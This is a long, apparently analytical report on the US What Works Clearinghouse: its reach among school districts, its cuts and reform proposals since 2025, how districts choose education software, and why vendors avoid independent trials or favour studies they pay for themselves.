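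A buyer who consulted another review service might well have got a different answer. Researchers compared ten American clearinghouses and found that they used different studies and reached different conclusions, according to *One of the biggest challenges for evidence-informed education?* (Pedro, 2026). Pedro likens a listing in the WWC to a Nobel Prize for educational research.

### Practice guides

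The clearinghouse responded to the charge of strictness mainly by introducing practice guides in 2007. For each guide, a panel of experts chooses a problem, such as pupils struggling to read, and agrees on recommendations. The panel may draw on its own judgement and on studies that fail the clearinghouse's standards, and it grades the evidence for each recommendation as strong, moderate or low.

A 2009 guide on struggling readers made recommendations with evidence grades ranging from strong to low. The panel recommended intensive small-group teaching of basic reading skills for pupils with low scores, and graded the evidence strong because 11 studies met the standards. It also recommended monitoring those pupils' progress at least once a month. Three studies of programs that included monitoring met the standards, but none tested the monitoring itself, so the panel graded that evidence low.

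Almost half of the 67 recommendations in the first 12 guides had low grades. Nelson counted again about a decade later and found a similar share, with 53 of 120 recommendations (44 percent) graded "minimal", the lowest grade on a newer scale. Frederick Hess, an education commentator, thinks the advice is often obvious as well as thinly supported, and satirizes it in *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*. He adds that in decades of training teachers and school leaders he had never met one who had used the service. His experience is anecdotal, but it fits the survey figures for teachers.

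Practice guides can help a teacher plan lessons, but they are less useful to someone choosing software. A district can read the guide on struggling readers and look for a product that supports small-group teaching, but it will not learn from the guide whether any particular product raises scores.

The guides are also slow to produce. Each one takes about three years, according to *Evidence Whac-a-Mole?* (Soldner, 2024), which Soldner wrote as acting director of the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the agency that runs the clearinghouse. Staff could work on only four or five guides at once, and many years might pass before they returned to a topic. Soldner proposed permanent teams that would follow new research across a broad field, such as literacy, and update the advice whenever the evidence changed.

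### Cost and delay

The first five-year contract to run the clearinghouse cost $26.5 million. The second, which went in 2007 to Mathematica, which had led the federal software study, had a budget of $53.3 million. That raised the annual cost from $5.3 million to $10.7 million. About 60 percent of each contract paid for producing publications, and the rest for such things as the website, publicity and the review methods.

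The contractors and IES first had to settle more than 60 technical questions, such as how many pupils a study could lose, and the first reports did not appear until 2006. By September 2007 the clearinghouse had released 89 intervention reports. The total cost of the first contract works out to about $300,000 a report. Much of that went on setting up, so later reports may have been cheaper, but IES had no measure of what each one should cost.

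In 2009 the delay moved to IES, which had to arrange an outside check of each report before release. IES aimed to complete the checks of intervention reports in 15 working days, but in the third quarter of 2009 they took more than 50 on average, compared with 7 a year earlier. The delay held up 20 reports by more than six months. IES officials blamed staff vacancies and a shortage of independent reviewers, since several of the experts they had relied on now had ties to the clearinghouse. IES cleared the backlog by June 2010.

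Nelson found that the clearinghouse published an average of about 19 intervention reports a year from 2008 to 2017, but only nine in 2018 and four in 2019. When he examined the site, about 70 percent of its intervention reports dated from before 2010. A 2007 report may still be a good guide to a method of teaching fractions, but probably not to software.

The clearinghouse was poorly set up to review software. Nelson found that it had no topic area for technology, and when it did a quick review during the pandemic of research on distance learning, only 15 studies met its standards. Sara Schapiro, who directs the Alliance for Learning Innovation, a coalition that promotes education research, told Education Week in 2024 that schools were receiving many generative AI tools that this kind of review could not yet handle.

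### How many districts used it

IES judged the clearinghouse by how many publications it released and how many visits its site received, neither of which shows whether a review helped anyone. The agency had set a goal that by 2013 a quarter of education decision makers would consult the clearinghouse before choosing programs. But when GAO asked, its officials were not sure that the survey needed to measure this would take place.

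GAO therefore ran its own survey, of a nationally representative sample of districts, and 74 percent of them replied. It remains the best evidence on how many buyers the clearinghouse reached, though it is now 16 years old. An estimated 42 percent of districts had heard of the clearinghouse, and 34 percent had visited its website at least once. Among the districts that had visited, 18 percent used it to a large or very large extent when deciding on effective practices. The share of all districts that relied on it heavily was therefore:

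34 percent × 18 percent ≈ 6 percent

The margins of error are wide, particularly for the 18 percent, and the true share could be between about 3 and 12 percent. About another quarter of all districts used the clearinghouse to a small or moderate extent. Only 11 percent visited the site at least seven times a year, and those who visited less often most commonly cited lack of time.

This calculation counts every district equally. If large districts used the clearinghouse more than small ones, it influenced schooling for more than 6 percent of pupils. The calculation also leaves out indirect influence. Of the 38 state education departments that answered GAO's survey (counting the District of Columbia as a state), 33 had visited the site, and 22 of those had used it in curriculum decisions. A district may have followed its state's advice without knowing that it drew on the clearinghouse. On the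 other hand, people who say they use research "to a large extent" may be exaggerating.

Teachers and principals seem to have known much less about it. GAO questioned 391 teachers at four education conferences and found that 341 had never heard of the website and only 18 had used it. Among 208 principals and other school administrators, 135 had never heard of the clearinghouse and 32 had used its site. These were not random samples, but people who attend such conferences are probably better informed than their colleagues, so awareness among all teachers and principals may have been even lower.

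Later surveys suggest that awareness grew. The clearinghouse gained prominence after Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act in 2015. Nelson cites a 2017 survey by Penuel and colleagues in which 61 percent of school, district and state administrators said they had found research through the clearinghouse, though generally not often. He also cites a 2019 survey by the EdTech Evidence Exchange, whose respondents were mostly members of education associations. In that survey, 59 percent had heard of the clearinghouse but only 14 percent used it to find research. Among teachers, 9 percent used it this way, compared with 25 percent of people in other education jobs.

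Penuel and colleagues and the EdTech Evidence Exchange got very different survey results because they asked different people different questions. Neither asked whether a review had changed a purchase, so nobody can say whether IES reached its goal of a quarter of decision makers. Nelson concluded that the clearinghouse was probably falling short, especially among teachers.

Website visits are a poor guide to how much schools used the What Works Clearinghouse, because many visitors were researchers. The Clearinghouse reported more than 733,000 visits in 2016. In a pop-up survey on the site between 2014 and 2016, visitors could select more than one role. Of the 654 selections, 269 were for researchers or university staff, 60 for schoolteachers, 38 for district staff and 14 for principals or their assistants. If visits in 2016 had the same mix, school and district staff made about 125,000 of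 them, while the United States had more than three million public school teachers.

Research findings can also reach classrooms without a clearinghouse. The Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research group, argues in *Mend, Don’t End, the Institution for Education Sciences* that the journalist Emily Hanford did more to change teaching through her reporting on reading than the clearinghouse did. That opinion would be hard to test, but teachers and parents could hear about Hanford's work without looking for it, whereas a district had to know the clearinghouse existed, find time to visit it and hope it covered the product the district was considering.

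### Cuts and proposals since 2025

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, cancelled many IES contracts, worth about $900 million in total according to FABBS's *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026). The department published no detailed list at the time, but Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) cited people familiar with the programs who said the cuts included the clearinghouse.

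Besides reviews, the clearinghouse lost a contract meant to improve the studies it would review. The institute's page on *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* describes a $23.3 million contract with the research firm Abt Associates to advise evaluators whose projects had federal grants, which should have helped more of their studies meet the clearinghouse's standards. The contract began on 15 January 2025 and ended on 10 February, before any of the advice could start. A shortage of sound studies was the main reason so many products had no rating, so the effect of this loss may appear only years later, when the studies come in for review.

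The clearinghouse survived in a smaller form. In February 2026 the institute announced in *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) that it had completed 271 study reviews since October and had changed its procedures to work more efficiently. This pace was faster than in 2018 and 2019, when the clearinghouse reviewed 122 and 127 studies by Nelson's count, but well below the average of about 1,300 a year between 2008 and 2017.

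Later that month the Institute of Education Sciences published *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences*, a reform plan by Amber Northern, a special adviser from the Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a conservative-leaning education think tank. Northern wrote that the clearinghouse had fewer users than before, that its larger reviews could take up to three years, and that many people now searched for evidence with AI tools and ordinary search engines. She also noted that researchers have little incentive to repeat one another's studies, so evidence on any single product builds up slowly.

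Northern advised the clearinghouse to stop reviewing individual studies and products and concentrate on practice guides and related tools. Staff would use AI to summarise the research on a topic and then decide which studies deserved a full review. Other organisations that serve educators could use the clearinghouse's criteria to judge popular products.

She bases her case for the guides on interviews with nearly 400 people, including officials, researchers and educators, who repeatedly called them the clearinghouse's most useful work. In GAO's survey, by contrast, an estimated 74 percent of the districts that used the clearinghouse had used intervention reports to inform decisions, and about 55 percent had used practice guides. GAO's sample was representative, but its survey is much older than Northern's interviews, and preferences may have changed. The two groups may also have wanted different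 things, with buyers looking for product ratings and people who advise teachers looking for guidance on teaching.

The plan also seems to undermine its own proposal for purchasing. Northern wants the clearinghouse to release its data in a machine-readable form, so that a purchasing website could show a district a product's evidence rating before it buys. That would address two problems GAO found, since buyers would no longer need to know about the clearinghouse or spend time searching its site. But if the clearinghouse stops reviewing products, the ratings will grow older unless another organisation takes over the work.

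The department could adopt the plan without Congress, because no law mentions the clearinghouse by name. But it did not commit to the recommendations when it published them, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). The budget Congress passed that month roughly maintained the institute's funding, according to Brookings's *Rebuilding IES to amplify the impact of education research on student outcomes*, so money from Congress was not the main obstacle either.

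By August 2026 the institute had announced new research grants, organised around fewer topics, partly in line with Northern's advice. She told Sawchuk and Lieberman (2026), for *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding*, that the reorganisation seemed so far to affect only the institute's research work. The institute had lost 161 employees in the first two months of the second Trump administration, and it was spending its money unusually slowly.

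The regional laboratories were in a worse position. As of 11 August 2026, the White House budget office had released none of the $53.7 million that Congress appropriated for them. In 2010, all ten laboratories told GAO that they spent time spreading the clearinghouse's findings, often at events where state and district officials could question the experts behind a guide.

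## How school districts choose products

In 2010 only about 6 percent of districts relied heavily on the What Works Clearinghouse, so nearly all chose products some other way. Morrison and colleagues give the most detailed account of how districts choose software. Of the 420 administrators and vendors they surveyed, 335 responded, including staff from districts in 31 states. They also interviewed 43 of the district staff and 10 of the vendors for 60 to 90 minutes each.

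The sample probably leans towards districts with a strong interest in technology, because the researchers recruited partly through the League of Innovative Schools, a network belonging to Digital Promise, the nonprofit that paid for the study. These districts are likely to be better than most at choosing software.

### From funding to contract

Morrison and colleagues divide a purchase into five steps. The district sets aside money, works out what its pupils need, finds products that might help, evaluates them and signs a contract. Their interviewees often left out the second step. Only nine described starting from a need, and seven of those were vague about how they had identified it. The other two had looked at pupils' test scores. Thirty-six had started from a product that they came across at a conference, through a vendor's marketing, or on the advice of a teacher or a neighbouring district.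 (Those counts add up to 45, although only 43 district staff gave interviews, so the paper contains a double count or a slip.)

Trial results might help a district rank products if it starts from a problem, such as poor scores in fractions, and compares several products that teach fractions. If it starts from a product instead, it only has to decide whether to buy it, and one satisfied customer may be enough to persuade it.

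Purchasing looks more orderly in a later survey. In spring 2023, 1,036 principals each answered questions about one product that their school or district had bought in the past two years (RAND, *SRI Procurement Survey, Spring 2023*, 2023). *Leveraging Evidence to Procure Educational Products That Work*, by Smith, Benge and colleagues, reports the results, and their answers were weighted to represent public schools nationally. The work was done for the LEARN Network, a project at SRI International funded by the Institute of Education Sciences. For core curriculum materials, 67 percent of principals said a routine review had prompted the purchase. For supplementary materials, 62 percent said a review of pupils' results had.

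These findings conflict less than they appear to. Core materials come up for review every few years, whereas Morrison and colleagues asked only about software. The principals could also tick any number of reasons from a list, so someone who had seen a good demonstration and then checked the test scores could tick both. The interviewees had to describe the process unaided, and may not have thought to mention a review of data. Smith and colleagues also note that exposure through vendors or peers played a part, especially for supplementary products.

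When a district is considering a product, a committee usually reviews it. One superintendent told Morrison and colleagues about a group of teaching and technology staff that met about four times a year, watched vendors present and scored their products on a rubric. The process for textbooks is more elaborate. Polikoff (2018), in *The Challenges of Curriculum Materials as a Reform Lever*, found that virtually every California district in a set of interviews used teacher committees, a complex rubric, several weeks of pilots and at least one formal vote. Districts did this even for books the state had already approved. They could consider trial results at any of these steps, but Polikoff saw no guarantee that they would choose the best book.

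Few of the people who choose products know how to read a trial. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 51 percent of principals said teachers helped to evaluate the product, 14 percent said district research staff did, and 4 percent said outside researchers did. The 14 percent does not show how often districts ignored experts they had, because some districts have no research staff and a principal may not know what the central office did. For the final decision, 67 percent of principals said district curriculum directors took part, 62 percent said principals did, and 60 percent said superintendents did.

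A senior person can also override the committee. For *The Challenge of Execution*, Fullerton and Miller (2023) interviewed 16 leaders of districts with between about 25,000 and 200,000 pupils. Several described heavy spending on products with no visible evidence to support it. One said top decision-makers often relied on anecdotes or their own observations, and that colleagues might not challenge them if they were senior enough.

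### What buyers say they rely on

Morrison and colleagues asked district staff how much their district relied on various kinds of information, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extensively). For rigorous evaluations, such as published studies, 81 percent chose 3 or higher. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and three other sources of information had higher average scores. The table gives average scores, with the five groups of district staff weighted by size, beside vendors' answers to the same questions about districts.

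| Source of information | District staff | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots within the district | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Other districts or consultants | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| The district's own principals and teachers | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Rigorous evaluations | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Less rigorous evidence, such as vendors' own studies | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Sales representatives | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Ratings on websites | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The paper's text ranks rigorous evidence directly after pilots, but the averages in its appendix put colleagues' recommendations above rigorous evidence for every staff group. The gap is tiny for principals.

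Staff and vendors disagree most about how much districts rely on vendors' own studies. District staff said they relied more on rigorous evaluations than on these studies, and vendors said districts did the reverse. Both sides have a motive for their answer, since administrators would like to think they are careful, and a vendor that has never paid for a trial would like to think customers don't mind. But vendors see many districts buy, while each administrator sees mainly one.

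The interviews fit the vendors' version slightly better. When the researchers asked what information went into decisions, 14 district staff mentioned references from other users, 11 mentioned research or evidence of effectiveness, 10 mentioned pilots and 4 mentioned expert review. Some of the 11 meant papers that vendors had given them. About a quarter of the interviewees mentioned evidence of effectiveness without a prompt, while 81 percent gave it at least a middling score when it appeared on a list. The figures may differ because people forget to mention sources they used, or because they tick a respectable answer that has little to do with what they did.

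One superintendent said third-party data was useful for talking points when recommending a purchase to the school board. Evidence used this way may help a purchase get approved without having influenced the choice. A survey question about "reliance" cannot distinguish evidence that influenced a choice from evidence that only helped justify it.

Other survey findings about research use also depend heavily on the question asked. In the federal School Pulse Panel of January 2025, 81 percent of public school leaders felt mostly or very confident about applying research, but only 34 percent said they often or always used journal articles or empirical studies when working on programs or policies. Holquist (2025) notes this gap in *School Leaders Are Confident in Using Education Research*. When the National Center for Research in Policy and Practice surveyed school and district leaders, however,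 the vast majority of those who helped direct money to programs said they used research for those decisions frequently or all the time.

Accounts of teachers' influence differ just as widely. The principals surveyed by Smith and colleagues ranked teachers and other leaders in their own district among the most influential sources of information, research in the middle, and professional associations and conferences last. Yet EdWeek Market Brief's *Teachers' Word Carries Weight in Choosing Products, Survey Finds* mentions a survey of 500 district leaders in which more than half said that recommendations from teachers who had tested a product rarely or very rarely led them to buy it for the whole district. EdWeek Market Brief's *4 in 10 Educators Lack a Voice in Choosing Ed Tech* reports an even more pessimistic view from teachers themselves. The principals may have been thinking of products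 for one school, where teachers have more influence. But if surveys cannot settle whether teachers have influence, they are unlikely to show precisely how much something as abstract as research matters.

### The 11 percent figure

The most quoted number about evidence and edtech purchases comes from a 2017 survey led by Michael Kennedy, a professor of special education at the University of Virginia. He and his colleagues prepared it for a symposium that Digital Promise held with the Jefferson Education Accelerator, a company that pairs education firms with districts and researchers. They asked 515 people in 17 states how important peer-reviewed research was when they bought or adopted a new technology product. EdWeek Market Brief's *Peer-Reviewed Research Not a Must-Have for Many K-12 Officials* gives the results:

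- 11 percent would flatly reject a product that had no peer-reviewed research behind it.
- 41 percent gave strong consideration to whether a product had such research.
- 41 percent considered it but did not think it essential.
- 7 percent would buy or adopt a product without strong research.

The sample was not nationally representative because Kennedy's group shared the questionnaire link through social media, discussion boards and its own members, and anyone who saw it could answer. About a quarter of the respondents were teachers. Abamu (2017) reports in *How Much Do Educators Care About Edtech Efficacy?* that 76 percent of the respondents either bought edtech for their school or advised on purchases.

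People have made the result sound harsher as they repeated it. Francisco and Epstein (2017), in an account of the symposium published on Digital Promise's website, wrote that 11 percent of decision-makers "demand" peer-reviewed research. That is a fair summary of the first answer, but they described all 515 respondents as leaders responsible for adoption decisions. They also wrote that the half who gave the last two answers either paid "lip service" to research or admitted that it played no role. Most of that half had said that they considered research but didn't think it essential, which is a coherent position.

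*How Do We Know If Ed Tech Even Works?* (Neuhaus, Oreopoulos and Kane, 2018) repeated the word "demand" right after a claim that schools buy most products with no evidence that they work. A reader could easily think the claim came from the survey, which cannot support it. UNESCO's *Technology in education* (2023) reported the survey's 11 percent as the share of teachers and administrators who "requested" peer-reviewed evidence before adoption, with no warning about the sample. IISD, a policy research institute, changed "requested" to "used" in its summary of the UNESCO report.

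The last version reverses the meaning. If only 11 percent used research, then 89 percent ignored it, but 93 percent of Kennedy's respondents said they gave it at least some consideration. Kennedy asked about attitudes, not about what anyone had requested or used in an actual purchase.

Even the correct figure, one respondent in nine, probably overstates how many buyers consistently rejected products without peer-reviewed research, because doing so would have left them little to choose from. Instructure, which sells software to schools, looked at the 100 digital tools that American schools used most in late 2024 and found that five met the federal standard for strong evidence. More than five may have had peer-reviewed research, since such research can fall short of that standard.

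Respondents to the same survey gave more weight to cost and fit. Cost was extremely important to 38 percent of them and very important to another 19 percent. Fit with the district's existing products and initiatives was extremely important to 38 percent and very important to another 27 percent.

### References from other districts

A reference from another district is quick and inexpensive to get, and the person giving it has no obvious reason to exaggerate. It can also cover things that a trial usually leaves out, such as whether the vendor answers the phone. Some interviewees told Morrison and colleagues that they sought out districts of similar size or with similar pupils, which is a sensible way to guess whether a product will suit their own schools.

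Many buyers find referees by asking the vendor for a list of current customers, and a business officer observed that any vendor will offer "someone who's fallen madly in love with me". Buyers can avoid this bias by calling a neighbouring district directly, but most referees can still report only whether people liked the product. The federal software study showed that teachers can like products that make no measurable difference to test scores.

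References from other districts also overlap. If a second district buys a product because the first likes it, and a third buys it because the first two have it, the third is relying on two references that both rest on one district's experience. A long customer list can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a pilot can show

In a pilot, a district tries a product in a few classrooms before buying it more widely. All but one of the people Morrison and colleagues interviewed used pilots to some extent. The typical pilot was informal, involved a small number of teachers, lasted less than two months and ended with the teachers giving their opinions. Only three interviewees mentioned collecting data on achievement or other evidence of effectiveness. Vendors were happy to take part. Six of the ten vendors described their pilots as closer to demonstrations, and several used free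 trials for teachers as a way to win a larger contract.

A few districts were tougher on vendors. One official made them run free pilots in several schools for six or eight months, then met with the principals and teachers without the vendor.

The large districts that Fullerton and Miller studied often used "pilot" to mean the first phase of a rollout. In these cases, the district had already decided to buy the product and ran the pilot to learn how to use it well. When leaders did pilot two products against each other, they mostly looked at which one schools found easier to put into use.

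Some districts also treat use as proof of success. *Five leading-edge K-12 districts' decision-making processes for EdTech innovations* (Dexter, Francisco and Luke Luna, 2021) examined one recent purchase in each of five districts known for their use of technology. For products that gave pupils access to content, leaders took the program's own usage logs as enough evidence that it was working. For products that taught skills, they planned to look at pupils' results later.

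A pilot is a good way to rule a product out. If usage logs show that hardly anyone logs in during a pilot with volunteer teachers and an attentive vendor, few pupils are likely to use the product after a general rollout, and a product that nobody uses will not raise scores. A pilot can also show that the software crashes on the district's laptops.

A pilot without a comparison group is a poor way to find out whether software helps pupils learn more. Suppose that pupils in a pilot average 500 points on a maths test in September and 515 in January. Pupils also learn maths from their teachers, so similar classes without the software might have gained 14 points over the same months. In that case, the software would have added only one point.

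Two other things can make the pilot look better than it should. Teachers who volunteer to try new software may be better than average at using it. And if the district picks pupils because they did badly on a test, some of them will have had an unusually bad day, so their scores will tend to rise on the next test even without the software. A pilot can also make a product look worse than it should, though this does not reliably cancel out the other biases. Morrison and colleagues point out that teachers and pupils new to a product may get less from it than they would after some practice.

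Neuhaus and colleagues recommend adding a comparison group and paying the full price only if the pupils with the software outperform that group by the amount the vendor promised. That would remove the largest error, but it would not make a small pilot precise. Suppose four classes of 25 use the product and four similar classes do not. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the 100 pupils on each side provide about as much information as 17 unrelated pupils, and the margin of error is about 0.67 SD. If the district can use earlier test scores to account for three quarters of the variation, the margin falls to about 0.33 SD, still several times larger than the effect of most programs.

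Payment by results would then depend heavily on luck. If a vendor promised a gain of 0.10 SD and its product did nothing, a pilot of that size would still show at least that gain over a quarter of the time. If the product delivered exactly the promised gain, the pilot would show a smaller one half the time. Cutting the margin to 0.12 SD, which is typical of large trials, would take about 60 classes.

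A big district has enough classes for a trial, and several smaller ones could pool theirs. All but one of the leaders Fullerton and Miller interviewed wanted to join a network in which researchers would help districts run evaluations. A phased rollout already provides most of what a trial needs, because some schools start before others. A district could draw lots to decide which go first. But only half of the leaders thought a lottery was feasible. Many objected that it would not put the neediest pupils first. One expected parents to complain whatever the result, either because their children had missed out on something useful or because the district had wasted the children's time. Another wanted researchers to supply the evidence but added, "We just don't want you to do that on us."

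### Whether buyers act sensibly

Much of this behaviour is reasonable given the information buyers have. A district might be choosing between two maths programs, one at $15 a pupil with an estimated effect of 0.04 SD and another at $40 with an estimated effect of 0.10 SD. If each estimate has a margin of error of 0.15 SD, the district cannot be confident that the more expensive program is better, but it knows that the program costs $25 more per pupil. The district can also be certain that a product won't work with its login system, and a good trial result won't fix that.

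Buyers also have reason to distrust the evidence vendors give them. The leaders whom Fullerton and Miller interviewed got their data most often from vendors, so the researchers examined the vendors' studies. All the findings were positive, but some came from very few pupils, some were significant in only one grade, and some measured only whether teachers or families were satisfied. Fewer than half of the district staff who responded to Morrison and colleagues were satisfied with the credibility of the evidence vendors submitted.

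Good evidence often arrives too late to affect what districts buy. Most of the districts Fullerton and Miller describe finalise their budgets in early spring, so a finding has to be ready by early December to affect the next year's budget, but state test scores don't arrive until summer. The delay is longer for textbooks. Polikoff estimates that the first evidence on maths books written for the Common Core, the shared standards that many states adopted around 2010, could not have appeared before about 2016. By then almost every district in California had already bought its books.

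Finally, a buyer may doubt that an average result applies to local pupils. Kennedy told EdWeek Market Brief that this is a familiar obstacle to using research. The concern is serious because results can vary, as with Cognitive Tutor, which did well in some trials and showed no benefit in others. The leaders Fullerton and Miller interviewed cared more about whether they could put a product into use than about its proven effect, because evidence from elsewhere meant little if their own teachers would not use the product.

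Doubt about whether a trial's results apply to local pupils is less persuasive when the alternative is calling another district. That district has different pupils too, and it usually has no comparison group. A buyer who rejects a trial in 50 schools as unrepresentative and then trusts one neighbour is relying on less well-controlled evidence of whether pupils learned more, though the neighbour is the better source on training, technical problems and support.

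The timing argument does not apply to renewals. By then a district has used the product for a year or more and has its own pupils' scores and usage logs, so it does not have to guess whether results from elsewhere will transfer. Yet leaders told Fullerton and Miller that they seldom dropped products for failing to help pupils. They usually dropped a product because money was short or because the person who had championed it had left. Even in the few cases where a district had data showing no benefit, leaders found it hard to stop using the product, because that meant admitting they had wasted money and children's time. Some said their school systems had used pandemic relief money to add programs without ending any old ones.

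Neuhaus and colleagues argue that too few tests take place because each district saves money by letting somebody else test a product. Kennedy thinks that vendors will seek evidence only if school officials "put their foot down". A district may be right to give price and fit more weight than a doubtful study, but when thousands of districts do the same, vendors have little reason to produce better studies.

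### What purchase records show

Nearly everything known about how trials affect purchases comes from buyers' own accounts, including most of the evidence that trials seldom decide them. Comparing records of what districts bought with the evidence available at the time would be a better test, but no published study appears to have done this for classroom software and trial results. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that their study relies exclusively on people's perceptions.

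The closest evidence concerns a different product, the packages of training, curriculum and advice that Texas schools bought from outside providers with federal grants between 2000 and 2005. *When Educators Are the Learners* (Forbes and Gordon, 2012) examined which provider each school chose and how pass rates had changed in schools that had used that provider before. Schools were much more likely to choose a provider that another school in their district had already used, regardless of how that school's results had changed. Familiarity may have been useful in itself, since the district didn't have to start a new relationship.

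The effect of past results is less clear. Schools seem to have leaned towards providers with better records at peer schools, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. More than half of the 124 providers served only one Texas school each, so schools had little to compare. The records were pass rates, which can rise for many reasons, rather than trial results. Schools also had hardly any rigorous research on the packages to consult.

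EdReports, a nonprofit, rates whether teaching materials match state standards. *The State of the Instructional Materials Market* (LaVenia, 2020) compared these ratings with a national survey of the materials that teachers used at least weekly. Products that had held a favourable review for more than a year had about one percentage point more market share, after allowing for how long they had been on sale. The link was stronger for older products. A gain this modest is plausible because districts replace core materials only every five to eight years.

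LaVenia worked for EdReports, which has an interest in showing that its reviews matter. The analysis also cannot rule out other causes, such as heavier marketing by publishers with good reviews. The ratings measure fit with standards, not whether pupils learned more. In English, 42 percent of the materials that EdReports had reviewed met its expectations, but only 16 percent of those in regular use did. In elementary maths, 25 percent of reviewed materials met expectations, compared with 35 percent of those in use, so buyers did not simply ignore quality.

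Counts of popular products need the same kind of comparison. Instructure's 5 percent figure would show that buyers neglect evidence only if a larger share of the products they passed over had strong evidence. If the share is also 5 percent among those products, schools are choosing from a market where few products have strong evidence.

LA School Report describes a search of recorded school board meetings that found more than 100 mentions of EdReports since January 2021, often by staff recommending a purchase. The mentions are evidence, independent of questionnaires, that ratings come up when districts discuss purchases. They don't show whether a rating changed the choice or, as with the superintendent's talking points, supported one that staff had already made.

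Better records are possible but hard to assemble. Polikoff, who collected textbook data from the five largest states, found that districts may not know which books their schools use, that one title can have several editions, and that some districts buy nothing because they use free materials. Officials may also resist sharing the data because they fear the state will start telling them what to teach. Yet Peak (2024), a reporter, obtained purchase records from 84 districts and traced at least $226 million in sales by one publisher, Heinemann. Peak cautions that districts may not use the textbooks they buy.

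## What vendors gain and lose from independent trials

A vendor that pays for an independent trial can't control the result. Michael Kennedy, who led the 2017 survey in which few buyers insisted on peer-reviewed research, told EdWeek Market Brief that a positive result can greatly help sales, but a lacklustre one can badly damage a company's reputation. He thought startups were especially vulnerable, and asked why an entrepreneur would take the risk if school officials don't much value research.

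### What a trial is worth to a vendor

To illustrate Kennedy's argument with invented numbers, suppose a vendor could sell up to $10 million of a product in the three years before a trial result goes out of date, and that extra copies cost almost nothing to supply. Some buyers will not buy without a good independent trial. The rest go by price, fit and recommendations.

Suppose a trial costs $500,000 and has a one in four chance of showing a clear benefit, close to the 23 percent that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found among large education trials. A clear benefit would win over the buyers who insist on evidence. If the result is poor or inconclusive, the vendor still can't sell to those buyers and loses a tenth of its other buyers, perhaps because a competitor tells them about the result.

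expected gain = (chance of a good result × sales to buyers who insist) − (chance of a poor result × a tenth of sales to the rest) − cost of the trial

| Share of buyers who insist | Expected sales won | Expected sales lost | Cost of trial | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250,000 | $675,000 | $500,000 | −$925,000 |
| 20% | $500,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 | −$600,000 |
| 40% | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
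| 60% | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |

The vendor breaks even on the trial when about 38 percent of buyers insist on one. In Kennedy's survey, only 11 percent would reject a product outright for lacking peer-reviewed research. If that is the share of buyers who insist on a trial, the vendor should expect to lose about $890,000.

If a vendor rated its chance of a good result at one in two, the threshold would fall to 18 percent of buyers insisting on trial evidence. At the original odds, having somebody else pay the whole $500,000 would lower it only to 23 percent, because the vendor could still lose existing customers after a poor result. The federal software study also removed much of that risk by reporting results for groups of products, and it drew 160 submissions.

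Vendors seem to think that few buyers insist on independent trials. When Morrison and colleagues asked ten vendors what set their products apart from competitors', eight named features such as ease of use, and two mentioned pilots or evidence of effectiveness. One vendor was willing to guarantee achievement gains, but another had run an efficacy study and found its districts did not value it. According to the newsletter Gap Letter, only 7 percent of edtech companies report investing in randomised trials. It also describes a survey of more than 300 universities in which evidence of outcomes ranked sixth among purchasing criteria, behind ease of use, price, features, services and the sophistication of the AI.

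A bad result can cost a vendor sales. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, found that Jefferson County Public Schools in Kentucky spent about $4.7 million between 2009 and 2014 on SuccessMaker, practice software then sold by Pearson. In 2014 the district's evaluators reported that the reading version was not improving pupils' growth, and that in most cases its users did significantly worse than the comparison group. The district stopped buying new licences. Pearson did not choose to be studied, and few vendors face a study like this because many districts cannot afford an evaluation department.

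### Studies that developers pay for

A vendor can also commission a study and decide afterwards whether to publish it. In the example above, a vendor that could hide every poor result, so that buyers saw only the successes, would need 20 percent of buyers to insist on evidence instead of 38 percent.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared the two kinds of study in the What Works Clearinghouse's collection. An early version of their analysis, which The Hechinger Report described in 2019, covered reading and maths studies going back to 1984. Independent researchers had carried out 96 of the studies, and the developer or distributor had conducted, paid for or otherwise taken part in the other 73. On average, the developers' studies reported gains 70 percent larger than the independent ones.

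Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same program to check whether developers had studied better products. In the early version of their paper, 18 programs had both developer and independent studies, and the developers' results were about 80 percent higher. The published analysis, which adjusted for other differences between studies and programs, found that developers' effects were 1.7 times the independent ones. On that average, a program that raises scores by 0.10 SD in an independent trial would show a gain of 0.17 SD in its developer's study.

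Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing findings. A government or foundation that funds a trial expects a report whatever the result, whereas a company can call a failed trial a pilot and not publish it. Education Week (2006) reported that researchers who submitted work to the clearinghouse had to sign a statement that they had not withheld related studies. This requirement did not affect companies that submitted nothing.

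Developers can also improve a result by choosing which pupils to count. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study whose researchers left out struggling pupils who had not finished the program but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. If evaluators dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of the pupils who used a program that had no effect, the program would appear to raise scores by about 0.35 SD, more than almost any program achieves in a large trial. Wolf found one developer's study that excluded pupils after randomly assigning them to the program.

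All the studies in the comparison came from a collection that reviewers had already screened for quality, so the gap may be wider among studies that vendors circulate on their own. Buyers may also struggle to tell independent studies from developers' own. Wolf often had to contact researchers to learn who had paid for their work. Her team counted a study as the developer's even if the company had hired outsiders to do it, but vendors may call such studies independent. Pearson defended SuccessMaker by pointing to studies by "an independent third-party evaluator", although it had paid for at least one study of the reading version.

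Wolf and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their plans in advance, so that nobody can change outcomes or drop unfavorable ones unnoticed. The Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness opened a registry for such plans in 2018. Registration would make a vendor's study more believable, but it would also bring back the risk of publicly failing, so vendors have little reason to register unless buyers reward it.

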